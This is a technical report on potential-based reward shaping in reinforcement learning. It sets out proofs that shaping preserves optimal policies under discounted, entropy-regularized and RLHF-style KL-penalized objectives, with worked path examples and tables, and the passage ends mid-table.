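# Potential-based reward shaping under entropy-regularized, average-reward, risk-sensitive and partially observable objectives

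## The guarantee under discounted expected return

Potential-based reward shaping gives a reinforcement learning agent extra rewards without changing which behaviour is best. Such an agent acts, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. In many tasks the only reward comes at the end, for instance on reaching a goal, and an agent that begins by acting at random can take a long time to get there. Designers therefore add smaller rewards for apparent progress, which is called reward shaping, but these can lead the agent to learn unwanted behaviour. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) recounts how Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle in 1998, rewarding it for driving towards the goal but not punishing it for driving away, and the bicycle went round in circles near its starting point.

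Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such failures to the form of the added reward and proposed a form that avoids them. The designer assigns each state a number, called its potential, and on every move the agent receives an added reward equal to the discounted potential of the new state minus the potential of the old one. They proved that adding this reward leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged. An earlier version of the idea comes from operations research, where Porteus (1975), in *Bounds and Transformations for Discounted Finite Markov Decision Chains*, studied ways of converting a decision process into an equivalent one that may be easier to solve. The course notes *Reward Shaping* (2025) credit him with a similar result under the name "transformation method".

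The theorem concerns an agent that observes the state of its environment and maximizes expected discounted reward. Many agents maximize something else, such as a long-run average or a risk measure, and many cannot observe the state. The theorem's two standard proofs rely on different facts, so changing the objective can invalidate one proof but not the other.

### Definitions

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function P(s' | s, a) that gives the probability of landing in state s' after action a in state s, a distribution over starting states, a reward function R(s, a, s') and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Following a policy produces a trajectory s0, a0, s1, a1, s2 and so on, whose return is the discounted sum of its rewards:

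G = R(s0, a0, s1) + γR(s1, a1, s2) + γ²R(s2, a2, s3) + …

The value V^π(s) is the expected return from state s under π. The Q-value Q^π(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in s and following π afterwards. The score J(π) is the average of V^π over the starting states, and an optimal policy maximizes J. V* and Q* denote the values under optimal play.

A potential Φ is a function from states to real numbers. The shaping reward for a move from s to s' is

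F(s, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s),

and the agent trains on R' = R + F. Primes mark quantities in the shaped process.

### Proof by telescoping

Add up the discounted shaping rewards along the first T steps of any trajectory:

[γΦ(s1) − Φ(s0)] + [γ²Φ(s2) − γΦ(s1)] + … + [γ^T Φ(s_T) − γ^(T−1) Φ(s_(T−1))] = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s0)

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel, leaving −Φ(s0) and a boundary term, γ^T Φ(s_T). If γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, the boundary term goes to zero as T grows, so shaping adds exactly −Φ(s0) to the return of every infinite trajectory from s0. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) compares this to a conservative force field in physics, where the energy for a journey depends only on its end points.

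Taking expectations gives J'(π) = J(π) − E[Φ(s0)]. The policy does not affect where the agent starts, so shaping changes every policy's expected return by the same constant and leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

Suppose an agent walks from A to B to a goal, with γ = 0.9, Φ(B) = 1 and Φ(A) = Φ(goal) = 0. The shaping reward for the first step is F = 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. For the second step it is F = 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1, which is discounted to −0.9. The total is 0, which equals −Φ(A). If the agent instead walks A, B, A, B, goal, the discounted shaping rewards are 0.9, −0.9, 0.729 and −0.729, and the total is again 0.

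By contrast, a bonus that rewards rises in potential and ignores falls, as in the bicycle experiment, can change the best policy. Suppose entering the goal gives a reward of 1, every step from A to B gives a bonus of 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. Walking straight to the goal gives a return of 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. Pacing between A and B forever gives 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …, or about 5.26, so the best policy never reaches the goal. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) tested a bonus of this kind on grid-navigation tasks with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, and no agent learned the task in 20 runs.

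A loop of L steps that begins and ends in s collects (γ^L − 1)Φ(s) from shaping, which is a small loss if Φ(s) is positive and a small gain if Φ(s) is negative. However, an agent that repeats the loop forever collects a total of −Φ(s), the same as on any other infinite path from s.

### Proof from the Bellman equation

The second proof works state by state. The optimal Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation, in which the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action afterwards:

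Q*(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s') + γ max_b Q*(s', b)]

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s') inside the expectation:

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max_b (Q*(s', b) − Φ(s'))]

The first three terms on the right are the shaped reward R', so Q* − Φ solves the Bellman equation of the shaped process. With γ below 1 and bounded rewards, that equation has only one bounded solution, so Q'* = Q* − Φ. Since Φ(s) is the same for every action in s, subtracting it does not change which action has the highest Q-value.

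In the example, let the agent also have the options of waiting at A and of going back from B to A.

| State and action | Q* without shaping | Q* with shaping |
|---|---|---|
| A, forward | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| A, wait | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| B, forward | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| B, back | 0.81 | −0.19 |

Both entries for B fall by Φ(B) = 1, and the advantage of going forward is 0.19 before and after.

The step that moves Φ(s') inside the maximum is valid because adding a constant to every option adds the same constant to the best one. This property is called translation equivariance, and the expectation has it too. If an objective replaces the maximum or the expectation, this proof still works only if the replacement is also translation equivariant and the new equation still has a single solution.

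Klassen notes that the same identities hold for any fixed policy π: V'^π = V^π − Φ and Q'^π = Q^π − Φ. The shortfall V* − V^π is therefore the same in both processes, so a policy that is nearly optimal in one is equally close to optimal in the other. Choosing Φ = V* makes every optimal state value in the shaped process zero, which is why designers often try to make the potential an estimate of V*.

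A similar identity holds during learning. Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, given the same experience, Q-learning with shaping makes the same updates to its table of Q-estimates as Q-learning without shaping whose initial estimates are higher by Φ(s). Agents that choose actions by the differences between Q-values in a state, as nearly all do, therefore behave identically in the two cases.

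### Policy invariance and ranking invariance

Policy invariance means that shaping leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. Ranking invariance is stronger and means that shaping preserves the order of all policies. Potential-based shaping has both properties under discounted expected return because it shifts J(π) by the same amount for every policy π. Müller and Kudenko (2025) state the stronger guarantee in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*.

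Other reward changes can preserve the optimal policies without preserving the order of all policies. In the path example, suppose the agent receives a penalty of 1 for every step from B back to A. Walking straight to the goal is still the only optimal policy. But waiting at A forever and pacing between A and B forever were both worth 0, and pacing is now worth about −4.74. The difference matters in practice because learning algorithms often stop short of the optimum. For this reason, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) suggests that preserving the whole order may be prudent.

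### What the guarantee assumes

The shaping reward and the return must use the same discount. If F uses some other factor δ, the potentials no longer cancel, and the agent collects an extra (δ − γ)γ^t Φ(s_(t+1)) at every step t. When δ is above γ, this repeatedly rewards the agent for being in states of high potential. In the example, if Φ(B) = 3 and F uses a factor of 1 while the agent still discounts by 0.9, pacing forever earns about 1.58, more than the 1.2 earned by walking to the goal. The guarantee allows γ = 1 if every policy is certain to reach an absorbing end state, which the agent cannot leave and where it receives no further reward.

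Φ is always bounded when there are finitely many states, but it can be unbounded when there are infinitely many. Suppose the states are numbered 0, 1, 2, …, the agent can either stay put or move up by one, and Φ(n) = γ^(−n). Moving up forever from 0 gives a shaping reward of 0 at each step, while staying at 0 forever gives γ − 1 at each step, for a discounted total of −1. Shaping therefore creates a preference for moving up, because the boundary term γ^T Φ(s_T) stays at 1 for an agent that keeps doing so.

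Termination causes more trouble in practice. An episode that stops after T steps keeps its boundary term, which can change the optimal policy because the agent's actions affect where the episode stops. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two exits. The first gives a reward of 0 and has potential 1000, the second gives a reward of 100 and has potential 10, and the state before them has potential 0. With shaping, the first exit yields 1000γ and the second 100 + 10γ, so the agent picks the first whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1. Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to zero in whatever state ends the episode. His previous proposal, setting only the last shaping reward to zero, does not work because the same imbalance can arise one step earlier.

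The theorem for infinite trajectories doesn't require terminal states to have zero potential, because an infinite process represents a goal as a state that the agent never leaves. If that state has potential c, the agent receives a shaping reward of (γ − 1)c on each later step. The discounted sum of these rewards is −c, which cancels the contribution of c to the shaping reward on entry. An episode that stops at the goal omits the later rewards, so setting the goal's potential to zero removes the contribution they would have cancelled.

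When potentials are negative, as they are when Φ is minus the distance to the goal, the rule makes shaping reward entry into any terminal state, including a fatal one. In the grid tasks of Khabibullaev and Dandekar, with a potential based on straight-line distance, an agent halfway along its path receives about +0.5 from shaping for stepping into lava and about +0.12 for its best step towards the goal. Dying is still never optimal, because shaping adds the same total over an episode however it ends, but agents with this potential died in lava more than twice as often early in training.

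It is less clear what the potential should be when a time limit cuts a training episode short. Müller and Kudenko apply the zero rule to the last state. Khabibullaev and Dandekar leave the potential unchanged there and bound the leftover term. With γ = 0.99 and a limit of 324 steps, it is at most about 4% of the largest potential. The right choice seems to depend on how the learner treats the cut-off. If it assigns no value to the future after the limit, the episode has really ended and the potential should be zero. If it bootstraps, filling in the missing future with its own value estimate, that estimate already contains −Φ(s_T), which cancels the boundary term, so the potential should stay. The same choice arises for a planner that searches only a few steps ahead, at the edge of its search.

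Finally, Φ must depend on the state and not on the action. With a potential Φ(s, a), the shaping terms would telescope to −Φ(s0, a0), which the agent can influence through its first action, and in the Bellman proof the potential would shift the values of competing actions by different amounts. Φ may also change over time. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) states the classical guarantee for a fixed potential, but Devlin and Kudenko (2012) extended it to time-varying potentials. The terms still cancel as long as the same potential value is added when the agent enters a state and subtracted when it leaves.

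### Necessity

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If an added reward F is not potential-based, then it changes the optimal policies for some combination of transition function and task reward. Such an F may still be harmless in a particular environment.

The penalty for stepping back from B to A, which is not potential-based, shows the gap. It did not change the optimal policy on the original path. But if the transitions are rearranged so that the goal lies beyond A and going forward from B leads nowhere, an agent at B should go back, for a return of 0.9. With the penalty, going back gives a return of −1 + 0.9 = −0.1, so the agent does better to stay at B forever.

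The original converse assumes that the designer knows nothing about the dynamics, so any state might follow any other. Jenner and colleagues use a much weaker assumption, under which the designer may know that many transitions are impossible, such as an agent jumping across a grid. Potential-based shaping with a bounded potential is still the only safe addition to the reward, provided that wherever two different next states are possible, separate actions could lead to them.

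When the transition function is fully known, Skalse and colleagues show that a much wider class of reward changes preserves policy invariance. The new reward only has to make the same actions optimal in each state, and it may change the values of inferior actions freely as long as they stay inferior. Far fewer changes preserve ranking invariance. According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), two reward functions order all policies alike exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, multiplication by a positive constant, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its expected reward; even fewer changes preserve a soft-optimal policy, which maximizes return plus an entropy bonus.

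## Why shaping leaves soft-optimal policies unchanged

Many algorithms maximize expected discounted reward plus a term that rewards the agent for choosing actions randomly or penalizes it for departing from a reference policy. *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin, 2019) lists better exploration and robustness among the reasons for adding such a term. The term changes which policy is best, so the original theorem does not apply directly, but both of its proofs still work with small changes.

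### The entropy-regularized objective

The agent has a prior policy π0, which gives every action a positive probability, and pays a penalty for departing from it. An inverse temperature β > 0 sets the size of the penalty. The score of a policy is

J(π) = E[Σ_t γ^t (R(s_t, a_t, s_(t+1)) − (1/β) log(π(a_t | s_t) / π0(a_t | s_t)))]

In each state, the expected log-ratio is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of π from π0, which is zero when the two policies give the same probabilities and positive otherwise. The policy that maximizes the score is called the soft-optimal policy. It stays close to π0 when β is small, while reward dominates the score when β is large. If π0 is uniform over n actions, the KL divergence equals log n minus the entropy of π, which measures how random its choices are, so the penalty favours more random policies.

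To find it, take a single state s and let Q(s, a) be the value of each action, counting later penalties but not the penalty for the present choice. The agent picks probabilities π(a | s) to maximize

Σ_a π(a | s) Q(s, a) − (1/β) KL(π ‖ π0)

Let Z be the sum of π0(a | s) exp(βQ(s, a)) over all actions, and let p(a) = π0(a | s) exp(βQ(s, a)) / Z. Substituting p into the expression turns it into

(1/β) log Z − (1/β) KL(π ‖ p)

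The first term does not depend on π, and the second is never positive and reaches zero only when π = p. The best choice is therefore p, and the best value is (1/β) log Z. At the optimum,

V*(s) = (1/β) log Σ_a π0(a | s) exp(βQ*(s, a))

π*(a | s) = π0(a | s) exp(β(Q*(s, a) − V*(s)))

The formula for V* is a log-sum-exp, a smooth version of the maximum. It approaches the largest Q-value as β grows and the average Q-value under π0 as β shrinks to zero. Putting it in place of the maximum in the Bellman equation gives the soft Bellman equation:

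Q*(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s') + (γ/β) log Σ_b π0(b | s') exp(βQ*(s', b))]

### Invariance for every policy

The telescoping proof hardly changes. Shaping with a bounded potential still adds −Φ(s0) to the discounted reward of every infinite trajectory from s0. The penalty depends on the probabilities in π and π0 and on the states the agent visits, and adding F to the reward alters none of these for a fixed policy. Hence

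J'(π) = J(π) − E[Φ(s0)]

for every π, whether or not it is optimal. Ranking invariance therefore holds for the regularized score as well as for the ordinary one.

*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues, 2022) gives the same result for each state: V'^π = V^π − Φ and Q'^π = Q^π − Φ. A policy within ε of optimal in the shaped task is therefore within ε of optimal in the original task, as with ordinary return.

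Their written proof has a small gap. It takes the value of a state from the log-sum-exp formula, which holds only for the optimal policy. For any other policy the value is an average,

V^π(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) [Q^π(s, a) − (1/β) log(π(a | s) / π0(a | s))]

Lowering every Q-value in the state by Φ(s) lowers this average by Φ(s), because the probabilities sum to one. The conclusion is therefore correct.

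### Invariance from the soft Bellman equation

The Bellman proof requires a translation-equivariant operation, and log-sum-exp is one. Adding c to every Q-value multiplies each term of the sum by exp(βc). The logarithm turns this common factor into an added βc, which becomes c after division by β.

Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this to prove invariance under any transition function. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour, so it matters which reward functions lead to the same behaviour. Their test is whether two reward functions give the same soft advantage, Q*(s, a) − V*(s), for every state and action. They work with β = 1 and no prior, where the soft-optimal policy is simply the exponential of the soft advantage. With β and π0 restored, their proof runs as follows. The optimal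 Q-values of the shaped task satisfy

Q'*(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γV'*(s')]

Add Φ(s) to both sides, write V'* as a log-sum-exp and move Φ(s') inside it:

Q'*(s, a) + Φ(s) = E[R(s, a, s') + (γ/β) log Σ_b π0(b | s') exp(β(Q'*(s', b) + Φ(s')))]

The sum Q'* + Φ satisfies the unshaped soft Bellman equation. For γ below 1 and bounded rewards, that equation has only one bounded solution, so Q'* = Q* − Φ and therefore V'* = V* − Φ. The Φ terms cancel in the soft advantage, so the soft-optimal policy stays the same.

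An ordinary optimal policy depends only on which action has the highest Q-value, but a soft-optimal policy also depends on the size of the gaps between actions. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that an observer can infer the best action from a greedy policy, and can also infer how much better it is from a regularized one. Shaping leaves the soft-optimal policy unchanged because it shifts all the Q-values in a state by the same amount, which preserves the gaps. Multiplying the reward by a positive constant other than 1 can change the policy because it scales the gaps.

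We return to the path from A to B to a goal, with the same actions, rewards and discount, and with Φ(B) = 1. The policy π0 chooses each action with probability one half, β = 5, and the goal has value zero.

| State and action | Soft Q* without shaping | Soft Q* with shaping | Probability in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, forward | 0.81 | 0.81 | 66% |
| A, wait | 0.68 | 0.68 | 34% |
| B, forward | 1.00 | 0.00 | 83% |
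| B, back | 0.68 | −0.32 | 17% |

Both entries for B fall by 1, so the gap between them stays at 0.32. The soft value of B also falls by 1, from 0.90 to −0.10.

As before, choosing Φ = V* makes every optimal state value zero. The shaped reward, averaged over next states, then equals the soft advantage, (1/β) log(π*/π0). In the example, this advantage is about 0.10 for going forward from B and −0.22 for going back. An agent that looked only one step ahead would choose the soft-optimal policy from these rewards, because the potential already accounts for the future.

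The same identity lets an observer construct a reward function that explains any behaviour in which every action has positive probability. With β = 1 and no prior, the logarithm of the observed policy works. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that this substitute reward gives the correct difference in value between any two policies, even if it looks nothing like the true reward. The result requires fixed transition probabilities and a fixed discount. The substitute reward for each action includes the average effect of V*(s') under the original transition probabilities, and that average is wrong if the action starts to lead to different states.

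*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the argument beyond finite state tables to general state and action spaces, including continuous ones, for tasks with a fixed number of steps. The potential may differ from step to step, but it must be zero after the last one, for the same reason as in ordinary episodic tasks.

### Language models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of tuning language models, uses the same objective. The prior is the model before this stage of training, and a reward model trained on human preferences scores each response. Papers on this method usually write β for the weight of the KL penalty, which is 1/β in this report's notation.

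*A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) gives an explicit form for the optimal policy, which multiplies the prior probability of each response y to a prompt x by exp(βR(x, y)) and then rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose a designer adds shaping rewards based on a potential over partial responses, with γ = 1 and a potential of zero once the response is complete. The shaping rewards for any response then add up to −Φ(x), where Φ(x) is the potential of the prompt alone. Every response to x gains the same factor exp(−βΦ(x)), which the rescaling removes. The potential can therefore reward promising partial responses during training without changing the optimal policy's probabilities for complete responses.

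If the designer treats the whole response as a single action, there are no partial responses to assign a potential to. Shaping then only adds the same constant to the reward of every response to a given prompt, which gives no information about which response is better.

*Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) states the KL-penalized objective and cites the 1999 theorem for the claim that potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policy. The claim is correct for this objective, but it follows from the soft version of the theorem.

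### Other regularizers

The logarithm is not essential to either proof. Geist and colleagues replace the KL penalty with any strongly convex function Ω of the action probabilities in a state. Strong convexity ensures that each set of Q-values has exactly one best distribution over actions. In place of the log-sum-exp they have

Ω*(q) = max_π [Σ_a π(a) q(a) − Ω(π)]

where q lists the Q-values in a state. Adding c to every entry of q raises the expression in brackets by c for every π, again because probabilities sum to one. So Ω*(q + c) = Ω*(q) + c, and the same π attains the maximum. Geist and colleagues also show that the resulting Bellman update shrinks the distance between any two value functions by at least a factor of γ, which means that the equation has a single solution. These are the two facts the Bellman proof needs. Hence Q'* = Q* − Φ for all these regularizers, and the optimal policy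 does not change.

One example is the Tsallis entropy, which can give poor actions a probability of exactly zero. In the version Geist and colleagues describe, if there are two actions, the first has probability (1 + Q1 − Q2)/2, clipped to the range 0 to 1. This probability depends only on the difference between the Q-values, which shaping does not change.

The penalty may also take a different form in each state, as in *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023). A KL penalty must vary in this way when its prior over actions depends on the state.

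Some penalties do not separate into one term for each state. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies convex penalties on a policy's occupancy measure, which records how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there. A designer might use one to encourage an agent to spread its visits widely. The Bellman proof does not directly cover such a penalty, because the penalty for an action in one state can depend on how often the agent visits others. The telescoping proof still applies because the occupancy measure depends on the policy, the starting states and the transition function but not on the reward. Shaping therefore still shifts every policy's score by the same constant.

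In other algorithms the reference policy changes during training. Geist and colleagues analyse a family of methods that penalize each new policy for departing from the previous one. The penalty then depends on the rewards the agent has trained on, because the previous policy does. Shaped and unshaped runs still produce the same sequence of policies if they begin with the same policy, the shaped run's initial value estimates are lower by Φ, and both runs compute their updates exactly. In each state, the shaped run's Q-values are then lower by the same amount for every action, so both runs choose the same next policy. Their value estimates still differ by Φ after the update, so the same reasoning applies at every step. If the runs begin with the same value estimates instead, they can pass through different policies on the way to the optimum.

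The guarantee can fail when the weight of the KL penalty, 1/β, depends on the rewards or values. Suppose two actions end the episode with rewards of 1 and 0.5, the prior is uniform, and the designer sets the weight to the largest absolute Q-value in the state. Without shaping, the weight is 1 and the agent takes the better action with probability 62%. A potential of 0.9 in the starting state and 0 at the end changes the Q-values to 0.1 and −0.4. The gap is still 0.5, but the weight falls to 0.4, so the probability rises to 78%. Rules that rescale rewards by their observed spread can fail in the same way, because shaping can change the spread and so the effective β.

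### An entropy bonus changes the optimal policy, but shaping does not

The invariance result compares two tasks with the same entropy regularizer, one with F and one without. It does not imply that entropy regularization is harmless, because regularized and unregularized tasks generally have different optimal policies.

The difference can be large in the path example, where an unregularized agent always goes forward. A designer might replace the KL penalty with a plain entropy bonus that has the same weight, 1/β = 0.2, and stops when the agent reaches the goal. Choosing at random between two actions then earns 0.2 × log 2, or about 0.14, on every step before the goal. If the agent collected this bonus forever, its discounted total would be about 1.39, which is more than the reward for finishing.

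| Objective | Forward at A | Forward at B |
|---|---|---|
| Return alone | 100% | 100% |
| Return minus KL penalty | 66% | 83% |
| Return plus entropy bonus | 46% | 36% |

With the entropy bonus, the agent at B is more likely to turn back than to enter the goal. Adding F does not change any row of the table, provided that the potential is zero at the goal, so shaping neither causes nor removes this tendency to turn back. The entropy bonus and the KL penalty differ here only by a constant of 0.14 per step. This constant matters because the agent can choose how long to stay away from the goal; it would have no effect if all episodes had the same length.

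Geist and colleagues show that if the penalty in every state lies between L and U, the ordinary value of the regularized-optimal policy is at most (U − L)/(1 − γ) below that of the best policy. For the KL penalty in the example, this bound is 1.39. The actual loss from A is only about 0.08, because the soft-optimal policy has an ordinary return of 0.82 instead of 0.90.

Together with the result on near-optimal policies, the bound implies that a policy within ε of the optimum in the shaped, regularized task loses at most ε + (U − L)/(1 − γ) of ordinary value in the original task. The potential does not appear in this expression. A designer who wants to approach the ordinary optimum has to weaken the regularizer, for example by raising β during training.

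### Shaping with the solution to an earlier task

Adamczyk and colleagues derived the invariance theorem differently, and their derivation also supplies a potential. Suppose an agent has solved a task with reward r, so it knows V* and π*, and now faces a second task with reward r2 in the same environment.

They first show that the soft-optimal policy for the second task also solves a correction task, whose reward is r2 − r and whose prior is the old solution π*. They then show how to change a prior without changing the solution. Replacing π* with the original prior π0 requires adding (1/β) log(π*/π0) to the reward. That term equals Q* − V*, which is the expected value of r + γV*(s') − V*(s). The two copies of r cancel, and the reward that remains is

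r2 + γV*(s') − V*(s)

This is the second task's reward, shaped with the first task's value function as the potential, so the second task keeps its own soft-optimal policy.

To extend the result to other potentials, Adamczyk and colleagues use a lemma from *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021), which shows that any function of the state is the soft-optimal value function of some reward. For a bounded Φ, one such reward is Φ(s) − γΦ(s'). Under that reward, every action in s has a Q-value of Φ(s), so the optimal policy is the prior, the penalty is zero, and V* = Φ. The resulting theorem covers every bounded potential and gives the same identities as Gleave and Toyer's proof, but for a general prior and temperature. Adamczyk and colleagues also state a converse, that no other kind of added reward is guaranteed to leave the soft-optimal policy unchanged.

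They tested the method in a small maze with goals in the two bottom corners, using β = 3 and γ = 0.99. Reaching one goal was the task already solved, and reaching the other was the new task. They solved the new task with and without shaping by repeatedly applying the soft Bellman equation to a table of Q-values until the values settled. Averaged over 10 random starting tables, the shaped version converged faster.

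Further tests varied the maze size and the position of a wall, with 5 samples for each setting. Shaping sped up convergence in every case, and by more in larger mazes. The wall's position was meant to control how much the two tasks' value functions overlapped, but it had little effect on convergence speed.

These experiments used exact dynamic programming on small mazes in a modified version of the Frozen Lake grid environment. The program had all the transition probabilities and rewards, so it did not have to explore, learn from samples or approximate values with a neural network. The results therefore don't show that shaping helps an agent find a distant reward, which is the usual reason for using it.

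The soft counterpart of Wiewiora's result on Q-learning explains the speed-up. Shaped learning from a given starting table is the same computation as unshaped learning from that table plus Φ. In the maze, the program could therefore have gotten the same speed-up by adding the old task's values to its starting table and leaving the reward unchanged.

The measure of convergence may also exaggerate the benefit. Adamczyk and colleagues tracked the largest change in any Q-value from one update to the next. When γ = 0.99, an error shared equally by all Q-values shrinks by only 1% per update, so it takes about 229 updates to fall tenfold. This error has no effect on the policy, which depends only on differences between Q-values in the same state. A potential with roughly the right overall level would remove most of the error, even if its details were wrong for the new goal. That may be why the position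 of the wall mattered so little. The policies may also have settled well before the Q-values did.

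## Which reward changes alter a soft-optimal policy

Potential-based shaping is almost the only reward change that leaves a soft-optimal policy unchanged. Many other reward changes preserve an ordinary optimal policy but alter a soft-optimal one, which changes whenever the differences between the Q-values in a state change.

### Solving for the reward

Write r(s, a) for the expected reward of an action, which is R(s, a, s') averaged over next states. The formula for the soft-optimal policy gives Q*(s, a) = V*(s) + (1/β) log(π*(a | s) / π0(a | s)), and the soft Bellman equation gives Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V*(s')]. Setting these equal and solving for r gives

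r(s, a) = (1/β) log(π*(a | s) / π0(a | s)) + V*(s) − γE[V*(s')]

Suppose two rewards R1 and R2 have the same soft-optimal policy, with the same transition function, β, γ and π0. The logarithm is then the same for both and cancels from the difference:

r2(s, a) − r1(s, a) = γE[Φ(s')] − Φ(s), where Φ = V1* − V2*

The two rewards therefore differ, on average over next states, by a shaping reward whose potential is the difference between their soft values. Conversely, the invariance proof shows that any such difference leaves the policy unchanged.

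*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* explains the result by counting. An environment with n states and k actions has nk expected rewards. The probabilities in each state sum to one, so the policy has only n(k − 1) independent probabilities, which leaves one free number per state. The path from A to B to the goal has four expected rewards and two independent probabilities. The two free numbers are the potentials of A and B, since the goal's potential is zero.

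An ordinary optimal policy reveals much less about the reward than a soft-optimal one does. If an observer knows only the best action in each state, a reward of 1 for that action and 0 for every other action explains the behaviour. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* suggests that any positive reward for the best action would work, but the amount has to be the same in every state. Otherwise an agent might give up a reward of 0.01 now to reach a state where the reward is 100.

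The penalty of 1 for stepping back from B to A left the ordinary optimal policy on the path unchanged, because stepping back was already inferior. But for the soft-optimal agent with β = 5 and a uniform prior, it cuts the probability of stepping back from 17% to about 0.1%. No potential can produce a penalty on a single action when the state offers another. The potential would have to satisfy Φ(s) = γE[Φ(s')] in every state under any policy that avoids the penalized action, and the only bounded solution is zero.

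Skalse and colleagues show that a Boltzmann-rational policy, which applies a softmax to the ordinary optimal Q-values, determines the reward to exactly the same extent as a soft-optimal policy. An observer can therefore infer as much about the reward from an agent with no entropy term in its objective, as long as the agent's action probabilities depend on the gaps between the actions' values.

### Rewards that depend on the next state

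When rewards can depend on the next state, some additions that are not potential-based also preserve the soft-optimal policy. Adamczyk and colleagues allow such rewards, so the converse they state, that only potential-based additions preserve the policy, is too strong.

Suppose an action in state s leads to X or Y with equal probability, and every action in X or Y ends the episode. Adding 1 to the reward for reaching X and subtracting 1 from the reward for reaching Y leaves the action's expected reward unchanged, so the Q-values in s and the policy don't change either. But this change is not potential-based. It adds no reward to the steps from X and Y to the end of the episode, where the potential is zero, so X and Y must also have potential zero. Potential-based shaping would then have to add the same reward for reaching X as for reaching Y.

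The error comes from adapting a theorem about rewards that do not depend on the next state. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* proves that a policy and a value function together determine a unique reward r(s, a). Adamczyk and colleagues restate the result for R(s, a, s'), replacing the expected value of the next state with its actual value, but a policy and a value function do not determine a unique reward of this kind. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for these rewards, the soft-optimal policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and any redistribution among next states that preserves each action's expected reward. The redistribution can also assign any reward to impossible transitions.

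Even with this correction, the converse is stronger than the one Ng and colleagues proved in 1999, under which a non-potential F may be harmless for some tasks. Under entropy regularization, the condition on F does not depend on the task reward, so for given transition probabilities, an F that is harmless for one task is harmless for every task.

A designer who wants F to preserve soft-optimal policies under all transition functions has to make it exactly potential-based. If F preserves soft-optimal policies under some transition function, its mean is potential-based there, so it also preserves ordinary optimal policies. If this holds under every transition function, the converse from 1999 applies and F must be potential-based.

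*Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) replaces γΦ(s') in the shaping reward with γE[Φ(s')], calculated from a learned transition model. If the model is perfect, this changes the reward by a term with mean zero, so the soft-optimal policy stays the same.

Computing the shaping reward with an imperfect model can alter the soft-optimal policy. Suppose an action leads to X or Y with equal probability, Φ is 5 higher at X than at Y, and the model gives X a probability of 0.6. With γ = 0.9, the action's reward is 0.45 too high. At β = 1, this multiplies the action's odds relative to the other actions by about 1.6, if the agent never returns to the state. Zhan and colleagues bound the resulting loss of performance and show that it vanishes as the model's error goes to zero.

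### Reward scale acts as a temperature

The table shows how several reward changes affect the policy in a single state with two actions, both of which end the episode. The actions have rewards of 2 and 1, the prior is uniform, and β = 1.

| Change | Q-values in the softmax | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 1 | 73%, 27% |
| State potential of 5 | −3, −4 | 73%, 27% |
| All rewards doubled | 4, 2 | 88%, 12% |
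| Action potential (1, 0) subtracted | 1, 1 | 50%, 50% |
| Action potential subtracted, then added back | 2, 1 | 73%, 27% |

Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant never changes an ordinary optimal policy, but here doubling them makes the agent more decisive. The same happens in longer tasks. If c multiplies every reward, the regularized score is

c × expected return − (1/β) × penalty = c × [expected return − (1/(cβ)) × penalty]

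so the soft-optimal policy for cR at inverse temperature β is the soft-optimal policy for R at cβ. On the path, doubling the reward with β = 5 raises the probability of going forward at B from 83% to 94%, exactly as β = 10 would. The soft Q-values do not simply double, because log-sum-exp is not linear, as Gleave and Toyer point out.

This is why the guarantee can fail when a designer shapes the reward and then divides the result by its standard deviation to keep its scale stable. If σ' is the standard deviation after shaping, the agent behaves as though it had the original reward and an inverse temperature of β/σ'.

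Suppose the designer measures the standard deviation on the direct walk from A to B to the goal, with β = 5.

| Potential | Rewards on the walk | Standard deviation | Effective β | Forward at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 1 | 0.5 | 10 | 94% |
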